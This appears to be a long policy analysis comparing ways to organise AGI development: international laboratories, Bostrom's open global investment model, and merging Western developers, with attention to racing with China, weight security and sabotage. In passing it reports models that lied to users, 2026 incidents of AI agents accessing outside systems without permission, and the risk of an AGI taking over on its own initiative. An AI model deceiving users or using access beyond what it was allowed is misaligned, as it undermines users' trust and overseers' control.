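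Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Both figures look too low. At CFG's cost per megawatt, xAI's Colossus 2 would already have cost about €40–50 billion by September 2026, and Forethought expects a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the coalition need not match American spending, because China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less. That is a good argument if the coalition only aims to build a respectable model, but it's less convincing if the aim is to reach AGI at the same time as the leaders.

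They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan, goes further and says that these countries "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers. But the 87 include people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California, and the coalition would have to persuade them to move back.

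| | European laboratory (CFG) | MAGIC | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trustworthy AI and a European industry | Preventing catastrophe | Independence from the US and China |
| Members | European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Any state that accepts the ban | Mid-sized economies |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | Support from member states | Tens of billions for infrastructure |
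| Site | One research centre, up to five computing sites | One neutral country | Pooled data centres, mainly in member countries |
| Security | An open tier and a guarded tier | An isolated, compartmentalised site | Less reliance on foreign-owned computing |
| Control | Votes partly weighted by investment | A treaty | Collective governance |
| Other developers | Carry on | Stop above the limit | Carry on |

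Other writers think middle powers should spend their money differently. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that countries like Britain and Canada won't win a race to build ever larger models, and that a near-frontier model is good enough for most factories and hospitals. Chatham House suggests becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands is through ASML. Both are sensible ways to benefit from AI as long as someone keeps selling it. If the sales stop, a country that specialises can threaten to withhold what it supplies, which a country that has only become good at using AI cannot do.

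A post by eva b proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without assuming that the superpowers will cooperate at first. Its supporters fear that countries too weak to compete will otherwise attach themselves to a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. If superintelligence is as dangerous as these supporters think, a middle-power project to build it would add to the danger.

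### What governments have paid for

European governments have spent substantial sums on AI, mostly on computers that many groups share. In 2024 the European Commission announced €800 million over three years to equip its supercomputer network for AI. Jupiter, the network's supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips. The EU's largest plan is for five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. Abecassis and colleagues count over €20 billion in EU commitments to this plan.

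Together, the gigafactories would have more than the 400,000 chips that Juijn and colleagues asked for. But they are separate public-private ventures that would serve many customers, and no single laboratory would direct them. The funding is also less certain than "commitments" implies, because the Commission's plan relies on host states and private investors for most of it.

Von der Leyen's promise of a CERN-like body has so far led to RAISE, a network for using AI in science that began with a pilot budget of about €107 million. The Centre for Future Generations thinks a well-designed RAISE could become the research centre of a CERN for AI. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* is much more critical and calls for a proper pan-European research centre.

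EFAI, the new laboratory of seven European states, comes closest to a jointly run international AI laboratory on the CERN model. But its private partners' pledges amount to less than 2% a year of what CFG's laboratory would cost, and the computing time the states are considering would use less than 3% as many chips.

Switzerland has probably done the most to apply CERN's principles to a language model. In 2025 its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training methods and details of its data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard rule of thumb puts the training compute at

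6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a third of GPT-4's, two and a half years after GPT-4 came out. It's also six times MAGIC's limit, so the ban would have made this open, public project illegal.

Outside Europe, Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, and India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion that includes national language models. None of these programmes is publicly known to have trained a frontier model.

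### Publishing results and guarding weights

CERN can publish everything because its results, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, would be hard to use for harm, but an AGI project could hardly publish its model weights, because people could misuse them.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose tightening access as models become more dangerous. At first, anyone could download the models. Later, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies, and eventually it would keep the weights and sell only the models' answers. The middle stage is hard to justify for anything close to AGI, because each licensed company is another place where the weights could be stolen.

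CFG would also divide the laboratory itself into an open tier for most research and a guarded tier for powerful models and sensitive work. Juijn and colleagues set the security of each tier on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, with levels 1 and 2 for the open tier and levels 3 and 4 for the guarded one. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers. Only level 5 could plausibly withstand an operation that those states treated as a top priority, which stealing an AGI surely would be. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might need level 5 later. But it would have to reach that level before the dangerous model existed, because improving security after a theft would not recover the stolen weights.

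### Spies among the staff

Bostrom's objection to recruiting staff worldwide applies most directly to a CERN for AGI, and he thinks keeping secrets could be daunting even among allies. The Manhattan Project supports his concern, although Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, so the project was relying partly on an ally's vetting.

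CFG would give only full members access to the guarded tier and exclude companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban but allow few people into the most sensitive research. Restricting access is probably the best available answer to Bostrom. But most members would be giving up their own AI for a laboratory they couldn't see into, and they might reasonably ask how they would know if the insiders were cheating.

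### Contracts in return for payments

Governments that pay for an international project usually want some of the money back as orders for their own companies. The European Space Agency distributes contracts roughly in proportion to contributions. CERN is less strict, but its purchasing rules help bidders from member states that have received too little in contracts relative to their contributions.

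An AI laboratory would find it hard to satisfy such demands. More than half of CFG's budget would go on chips and networking, and most of that money would leave Europe. Members could compete only for the buildings, jobs and research programmes. If every country that CFG considers a suitable founder joined, the laboratory would have 33 members and at most five computing sites, so at least 28 members would not host one.

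Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments would favour projects that help their own industries, so they would limit the board to high-level strategy and leave the choice of programmes to the laboratory's staff. Less sensitive programmes could take place at partner institutions across Europe, which would give more countries something to show their voters. This division of decisions might work for research grants, but the board would still choose the sites, which are worth billions, because that is a strategic decision.

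### One more competitor

A joint laboratory, like an Intelsat-style AI project, would need a binding ban to stop rival projects. Bostrom doubts that any version feasible today would attract enough chips and researchers to gain a commanding lead, or could keep up with companies.

Delays in setting up the project would make this worse. Belfield notes that while governments were still planning a partnership, companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips. He proposes promising early to buy the next generation, which would at least keep the project from starting with old hardware.

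Hausenloy and colleagues agree that a laboratory is not enough and make the ban central to their plan. The European and middle-power proposals have no ban, because their main aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. CFG hopes the laboratory's research would find safer methods that others might then adopt. But if the laboratory came close to the frontier without finding them, the leading companies would have another rival and even less reason to slow down.

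Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI could be fairer than an American national project and more acceptable to other great powers. He also thinks states might be more willing to give up their own projects for a joint laboratory than for an American company. That would be an important advantage if the United States and China ever wanted to stop racing, but he sees little sign of the political will.

### What survives secrecy

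Because MAGIC would operate in secret, it would have little in common with CERN beyond shared ownership of a single facility. Its daily work would be more like that of Los Alamos, but under a treaty. The middle-power coalition would also have commercial and strategic secrets to protect from the start. Abecassis and colleagues cite both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for the coalition, and Airbus is arguably the better comparison because the coalition wants to compete with American companies.

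CFG's open tier keeps the most of the CERN model. Its researchers could publish, work with outsiders and draw on universities across the continent. If its members also adopted equal votes and contributions based on income, it would be a real CERN for AI. But to stay open, it would have to leave the most capable models to the guarded tier, so it could study AGI but not build it.

Even open safety research might need to keep some methods secret. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the abilities of a larger model from a smaller one that is easier to understand. If other developers applied that method to the largest models, they could make those models much more powerful.

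## Open global investment as the private alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an open global investment model to avoid the new institution and heavy public spending that a consortium or joint laboratory would need. Companies would go on building AGI, people all over the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though today's companies match it imperfectly, and he says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction. It is still the strongest case against a government-led project, because it rivals such a project on fairness and stability as well as speed. Open global investment fails the IAPS test, since the government could block a training run or a release but would not acquire the AI model.

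### A company open to the world

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, AGI Corp, though he also allows for several companies and doesn't say which version is better. AGI Corp trades on a stock exchange and has three classes of shares, all of which earn profits. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders and other key parties. Foreign governments, even rivals of the United States, could also invest, with each country limited to perhaps 20%.

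The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how far votes can depart from ownership. If Class C made up 1% of the shares and Class A the rest, the Class C holders would have

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91% of the votes.

A country that had bought its full 20% in Class A shares would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread, so how Class C shares were allocated would matter much more than the 20% cap.

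Friendly governments could help AGI Corp gain a lead over its competitors by subsidising it or restricting their access to chips. AGI Corp could also buy those competitors if the US government waived antitrust law. The US government could still forbid a release, stop development until the company met safety standards, and vet its technical staff.

### Making seizure difficult

American leaders would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also use the same legal devices as oil and mining firms in unstable countries, such as holding some intellectual property through overseas companies. It would put many of its data centres abroad, as far as security allowed, so that no single government could confiscate everything.

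Bostrom also suggests giving each of M foreign countries a cryptographic key, which it would use to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would run only while at least N messages kept arriving. If any k countries should be able to halt the machines, but no fewer, the rule is

N = M − k + 1.

With nine countries and six needed for a halt, N is 4. If six countries stop sending, only three messages arrive and the machines stop. If five stop, four still arrive and work continues.

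This design is better than a switch that needs a signal to shut the machines down, because a government that seized a data centre could not keep it running by cutting the cables. But that government would need only four countries' cooperation, or four stolen keys, to keep the machines running. It could also try to replace the hardware that checks the messages.

Bostrom also counts on rich and influential shareholders in many countries to oppose a seizure.

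### The inequality calculation

Americans make up about 4.2% of humanity, so a US national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership. Bostrom measures the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, one lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of the total that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own between them. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is

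G = 1 − 2B.

Suppose all Americans have equal stakes in the national project. The curve stays at zero for 95.8% of humanity and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a thin triangle, so

B = ½ × 0.042 = 0.021 and G = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

The Gini coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of public shares but about 35% of all wealth. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than a national project.

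The stock figure could easily be too low, though. If a fraction p of humanity owns no shares and the coefficient among the owners is g, the overall figure is p + (1 − p)g. If a fifth of humanity owns shares, directly or through pensions, and g is 0.8, the overall figure is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the advantage disappears. The comparison therefore depends on a number that, as Bostrom acknowledges, standard databases don't measure precisely. However, he also makes a generous assumption about the national project, which is that Americans would hold equal stakes. If the coefficient among them were 0.5, the project's figure would rise to 0.98.

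Bostrom expects taxation to widen the gap substantially in favour of open investment, but the effect depends on who receives the revenue. If governments took a fifth of the profits and spread it equally over humanity, a Gini coefficient of 0.91 would fall to 0.8 × 0.91 ≈ 0.73. If the same fifth went only to Americans, the coefficient could be as high as 0.92. In practice, the host country would collect most of the company's taxes, and the shareholders' home countries, many of them rich, would tax the dividends. Competition between several AGI companies might do more for the poor, because lower prices would benefit customers everywhere.

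### Shares and votes

The calculation equates a stake in the profits with a say in decisions. An American citizen has one vote regardless of wealth, cannot sell it, and uses it to choose the people who command the army and write the laws, whereas a shareholder can buy more votes, but they apply to only one company. Still, a Kenyan or a Korean can buy a share but can't vote in an American election. Bostrom also doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control, given how few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project.

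Anthropic's share structure shows why the Gini coefficient is a poor measure of control. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the other 49.9% were spread like world stock ownership, the coefficient for votes would be about

0.501 × 1 + 0.499 × 0.91 ≈ 0.96,

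the same as for the national project. Yet seven people could outvote everyone else in the company, while the national project would give equal votes to more than 300 million.

Large investment funds also reduce people's control over their shares, because the funds usually cast the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares this to citizens delegating power to elected representatives, but most savers probably choose a fund for its costs and returns and have little idea how it votes. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. This would help, although the poorest countries would have the least money for it.

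### Two vetoes

AGI Corp could develop or deploy a system only if it and the host government both agreed, whereas a government running its own project could proceed alone. Bostrom thinks this "dual veto structure" could make an extreme concentration of power less likely. He thinks the same of a company's greater openness compared with a secret project run by security agencies.

The US government and Anthropic each used something like these vetoes in 2026. The Commerce Department held up Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic kept two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. Bostrom recognises that if one company gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it. A company's veto is therefore strongest when the company has no competitors, which is also when its own misuse of power would be most dangerous.

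The government's veto works only if officials know what the company is doing. Bostrom suggests regular meetings or embedded officials, which would help. But the closer the two sides get, the less independent their judgements will be. A second veto also adds no protection if both sides want the same thing, such as beating China whatever the risk.

### Property law against treaties

Bostrom argues that foreigners could trust American property law more than an American promise to share a project. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, and to keep cooperating after the war unless both sides ended the agreement. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. Even a treaty ratified by the Senate gives foreign governments no remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a law overriding it. The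 Fifth Amendment's protection of property is much harder to repeal, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

One of Bostrom's own examples weakens this argument, because the remedy under property law came a century late and the owners didn't want it. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux, who had never wanted to sell, have refused the money because they want the land.

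A government that seized AGI could likewise keep the model and pay the shareholders. Compensation might satisfy a pension fund, but not a foreign state that had invested to gain influence over the technology. Property law also protects investors least during a conflict between states. Bostrom notes that US emergency laws have allowed the government to freeze or seize foreigners' assets, and the most likely targets are the rivals his proposal is meant to reassure. He would add a treaty to the company's protections if one became possible.

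### Replies to critics

When Bostrom published the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that the host government could watch the company closely, and that officials in a government laboratory might try the same thing. The comparison is fair, but his answer relies on ordinary regulation, and the United States has no broad law on AI development. The protections against government seizure could increase the danger, because a government might need to take control of a company that was itself seizing power.

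Bostrom said that all the governance models face the risk of an AGI trying to take over on its own initiative. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed because the institute's plan to halt development before superintelligence addresses that risk directly. Bostrom accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether should choose a different model.

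The computer engineer Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Each Anthropic co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the price of the company's November listing, so that tax would have raised nothing from them. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

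Another reader called wealth an arbitrary way to choose who controls AGI, and feared that a temporary arrangement would become permanent because its owners would be too powerful to remove. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, but it has no expiry date. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, set a target for replacing their interim rules.

Several critics doubted that states would respect shareholders. One wrote that President Trump had made American guarantees worthless to foreign governments. Bostrom thought this overstated, and pointed out that foreigners still buy US assets and that yields on 30-year government bonds are not especially high by historical standards. This is evidence that investors expect the US government to pay its debts, but not that they expect it to let foreigners vote on a technology with military uses. When a reader raised China's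 weaker property rights, Bostrom said that they make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable.

He concedes that the United States might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, and that China might build its own even if it owned American shares and trusted Washington to honour them. He hopes only that shareholding would make rivals a little less desperate. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, a summary of the debate, rates the model as reducing international conflict, but many of its ratings are its own judgements. No country has yet tested the idea.

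### Listed companies in late 2026

One reader of the paper had called public listing a key step towards the open global investment model. Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that, until recently, people who wanted to invest in AI mostly had to buy shares in companies with other large businesses, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November.

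Anthropic's listing supports Bostrom's claim that AGI does not need government money. The listing and a private placement together raised $107.3 billion, about 230 times the Senate's proposed cap for the Genesis Mission. The Tech Portal also reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Nine months before the listing, the Pentagon had threatened the company with compulsion. Investors still wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), so they evidently thought their property was fairly safe.

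The listing did much less to spread control. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes worth about $159 billion and $149 billion at the listing price, but that those shares carry no votes. A foreign government could therefore buy a share of the profits but not a decisive say. Because impatient shareholders can't replace the board, Anthropic may find it easier to turn down dangerous but profitable work. This structure also leaves the company's half of the dual veto with very few people.

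The government's side of the model is less developed. The White House accord is voluntary. The US government has not promised to leave AI companies in private hands, and some officials have discussed having it acquire shares in them. No group of foreign countries is publicly known to hold keys that could stop an American data centre. OpenAI may explore a listing as early as 2027, and could still choose to give outside investors more votes than Anthropic did.

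## How merging developers would affect speed, racing and security

Bostrom's model works with one AI company or several, but most of the government-led designs could merge the leading developers into a single project. The fullest analysis of whether a merger would help is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They call development centralised if only one Western project trains the most advanced models from scratch, either because the developers have merged or because the government has shut down all but the leader. "Western" here effectively means American, since they expect nobody outside the United States and China to be able to build AGI soon. Companies would still count as separate projects even if each needed a regulator's permission for large training runs.

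A consortium of every frontier developer would be centralised in this sense, but a contract with one company or a project at a national laboratory would be centralised only if the government also stopped everyone else from developing frontier AI. Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They can't tell whether it would increase or reduce racing with China, or the chance that someone steals the model weights.

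### Racing at home

A merger would remove the pressure on companies to put speed before safety, but Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit might be small. Teams inside one project may still race each other, and a government could use regulation to restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes rewards caution, because a company may look for faults in a rival's model, publish safety research to seem responsible, or sell a safer product if customers want one and can recognise it.

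One reader commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's post doubted that competition was having this effect, since companies had shared little safety research that was directly useful in products. The reader later added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had kept using them because they were so capable. Someone defending the post agreed that this was a small point against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would behave much better. They guessed that two projects were probably better than one or six.

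The same reader had a more basic objection, which would apply even if nobody was racing. Each new AGI is like a ball drawn from an urn that contains some dangerous ones, so more projects mean more draws. If each of n projects independently had a 5% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

or 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five.

But having more projects also raises the chance that at least one learns to make AGI safe. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have learned to do so, than one project with a two-in-five chance of learning it. He and the reader disagreed about whether one safe system can make up for one dangerous system. The reader thought it could not, because killing or extorting people is much easier than protecting them. Davidson expected one responsible company to do a lot of good over the next few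 years, for example by producing convincing evidence of a danger or a method that others could copy. He acknowledged that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

If Davidson is right about both periods, a government should keep several projects now and be ready to merge them later. The calculation also exaggerates the difference, because companies that train their models in similar ways will probably make similar mistakes. The risk depends on the number of risky systems, which may differ from the number of projects. One project that trains ten systems in a row takes more chances than three projects that train one each, though it could more easily stop and investigate a warning sign.

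### How much time the pooled chips are worth

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Three equal developers merge and put all their chips into one training run, which can then be three times as large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The number of months, t, that a single developer would need to reach the same size is given by

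5^(t/12) = 3, so t = 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 8.2.

The merger therefore gains a one-off lead of about eight months of scaling. If the reorganisation delays the work by more than that, the merged project will finish later than its members would have on their own.

Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year for the growth rate, which puts the gain from merging between 7.4 and 9.5 months. The gain is larger when growth is slower because a lone developer would take longer to catch up. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5 times a year, and if training runs slowed to that pace, the gain would be more than 14 months. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. At fivefold annual growth, that is a gain of 10 to 12 months, in line with their own figure of about a year.

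Real developers have unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025. If three companies had 50%, 30% and 20% of their combined chips, merging would only double what the largest already had, a gain of about five months. Developers also rent much of their compute. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, so the government would need the owners' cooperation as well as the developers'.

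A merger could also offer more than a bigger final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most of the computing goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. A merged project could stop three teams from repeating the same failed experiment, but it could also cancel an unusual experiment that would have worked.

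Nobody knows how long the disruption would last. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model about eight months later, but the two already had the same owner. Rival companies would have to combine their code, pay and management, probably while losing staff. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and research priorities, and that a badly run organisation might be slower than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget.

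The researcher John Wentworth expected a merger to slow progress massively and thought this was the most important consideration the post had missed. The example in the discussion that followed was nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding concentrated on one type of large reactor. Others replied that fusion was hard and had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the example is weak evidence. People who want more time to make AI safe might welcome the delay. Davidson and Hadshar found that position reasonable but disagreed, because they thought bureaucracy would also make the safety work less competent.

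### Racing with China

A longer American lead over China would also ease the pressure to hurry. Davidson and Hadshar think this is more likely if the winner takes nearly everything and if governments act rationally and judge the size of the lead correctly. But China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers.

Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Suppose that the lead starts at seven months, the merger gains eight months and costs D months of disruption, and China gains C months by responding. The new lead is

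7 + 8 − D − C months.

If China merged two equal developers without disruption, and its training runs were also growing fivefold a year, C would be about five.

| American disruption (D) | Chinese gain (C) | Change in the lead | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | +5 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | None | 7 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | −3 months | 4 months |
| 10 months | None | −2 months | 5 months |

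The same merger can thus add five months to the lead or take three away. In the second row, the lead stays the same, but both countries reach any given level of compute five months sooner, so researchers have five months less to work out how to control the resulting AI. A merger disrupts work before it makes a larger training run possible, so one that begins when AGI is only a few months away would probably just waste those months.

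China might lack the chips to respond, which would make C small, or it might merge its developers faster than the United States could. Davidson and Hadshar also worry that pausing would be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a longer lead. Theft of the weights could eliminate most of the lead, whatever the other numbers were.

### RAND's five security levels

CFG's plan for a European laboratory takes its security scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identify 38 ways to attack an AI developer. Each level of the full scale corresponds to a kind of attacker that it should usually stop.

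| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and company insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

An AGI project would need level 5. No public, independent rating shows where each company stood on this scale in 2026, but they are very unlikely to have reached level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 proposed controls, aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because these have to be planned years ahead. In several incidents during 2026, companies' AI agents accessed outside systems without permission, which is a different failure from theft but suggests that the companies' control was not tight.

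### One target or several

If nothing else changed, a merged project's model weights would be harder to steal. The project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money to spend on security than any one company, and would probably get the government's best protection.

However, merging would also create security risks. In a simple example from Davidson and Hadshar, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, so there are more than three times as many people to bribe, blackmail or fool. A thief who got in would also find the best work of all three companies in one place. The merger might also persuade China to attack earlier and harder, before the new defences are ready. This danger is serious if level 5 takes two or three years to build.

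The reader who proposed the urn gave some numbers for the other side. If a spy agency had a 50% chance of robbing a single project, and splitting its effort among three companies cut its chance against each to 33%, it would still have a

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

chance of robbing at least one. For the three companies together to be as safe as the single project, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%. This assumes that all three have equally good models. If one is well ahead, stealing from the others gains the thief much less.

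Davidson and Hadshar reply that separate projects need to be secure enough, not as secure as a merged one. They expect that the US government could provide level 4 protection, and maybe level 5, to between two and five projects. If so, much of the security argument for merging disappears. This is plausible because the government already protects secrets at many contractors, but Davidson and Hadshar say they are not security experts. Their estimate also doesn't cover six or more developers, so the government might still have to choose whom to protect.

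A merger would probably do more to protect model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Most thieves would probably give up if the defences improved, but China has the skill and a growing motive to keep trying.

Ideas can leak, as model weights can. A later report by RAND defines five similar levels for protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques behind AI progress. Merging could make these insights harder to protect, since researchers who knew one company's methods would learn those of the others. The project could keep its teams apart, but it would then lose some of the speed that merging was meant to provide.

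### Would a crash programme provoke the race it fears?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Most calls for a national race rest on these assumptions. If they hold, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. China would keep pace by stealing the project's work if its spies could get in. Otherwise, it would have a reason to attack before the project finished.

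Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not act against a US project, and reject all of them. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might keep the project secret, but its energy use, supplies and researchers would reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could pause to make its system safe.

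They conclude that the two governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to swap the 2 and the 0. On the usual reading, it would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a government should do so too when

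10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

With these payoffs, a government should hold back even if it is only 12% confident that its rival will too. But the payoffs are invented, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the required confidence would be above 50%. Both governments would then probably insist on inspections before holding back. Katzke and Futerman propose inspections, and think they could work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI.

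Their argument applies to any American project that seems close to superintelligence, including a private one. A merger would also send China a signal. One reader argued that China's incentive to steal a model of a given ability should be the same whoever built it. The reply was that a US government decision to pool everything would itself convince Chinese leaders that AGI mattered more than anything else and that Washington meant to dominate. A merger for safety, with foreign inspectors, would send a different message, but Davidson and Hadshar considered this much less likely than a merger to beat China.

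Taiwan is a likely place for such a conflict to start because of its chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar mention a Chinese blockade as one possible response to an American merger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to interfere with a project that seeks a monopoly. They call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. Training runs often fail by accident, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable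 cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

A desert compound for a new Manhattan Project would be an obvious target. Satellites could see it, and some of its staff would be Chinese nationals, who make up a large share of top AI researchers. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no country could count on finishing such a project and governments should accept this and agree on rules, as they did for nuclear weapons.

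The prediction that rivals would sabotage a merged project is much less certain than its proponents suggest. They themselves note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run. A merged project could also use several data centres, although its leaders and central code would remain a single target.

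*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a problem for anyone who hopes that sabotage will keep the peace. If projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is far more dangerous to rely on. This is awkward for supporters of a merger, because the level 5 security that would keep the weights from China would also block the hacking and infiltration that China could otherwise use to slow the project down.

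### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs from 1 (best) to 7. Speed means how soon a project started in late 2026 would probably reach AGI, and security means how well it could protect its weights once it was running.

| Design | Speed | Security | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with open investment | 1 | 6–7 | Nothing to reorganise, but uneven protection and data centres abroad |
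| Contract with one leading company | 2 | 3 | Little disruption, and one company for the government to protect |
| Company consortium | 3 | 4 | Pooled chips, but a difficult merger and a large staff |
| State-run or nationalized project | 4 | 2 | State protection, but lawsuits and departing researchers |
| Intelsat-type consortium | 5–6 | 5 | Uses existing companies, but needs a treaty and sites in several countries |
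| National laboratory | 5–6 | 1 | Has classified networks and cleared staff, but lacks chips and AI researchers |
| CERN-type laboratory | 7 | 6–7 | New institution, new hardware and an international staff |

The top and bottom of the speed ranking are the most certain. The separate companies rank first because they are already training models. A new international laboratory ranks last because it would have to negotiate its founding agreement, recruit staff and build data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A consortium, which ranks in the middle, would overtake a single contractor, and perhaps the separate companies, if it could merge in much less than eight months and still get the chips.

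The security ranking is weaker because it rests on how the defences should work, not on measured rates of theft. National laboratories rank first because they have experience protecting secrets, but nobody has tested them with a frontier project that was foreign spies' top target. Private companies would move up several places if the government gave level 4 protection to the leading few, which it could do without merging them, and if those companies kept their best models at home.

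## Who could stop or misuse each kind of project

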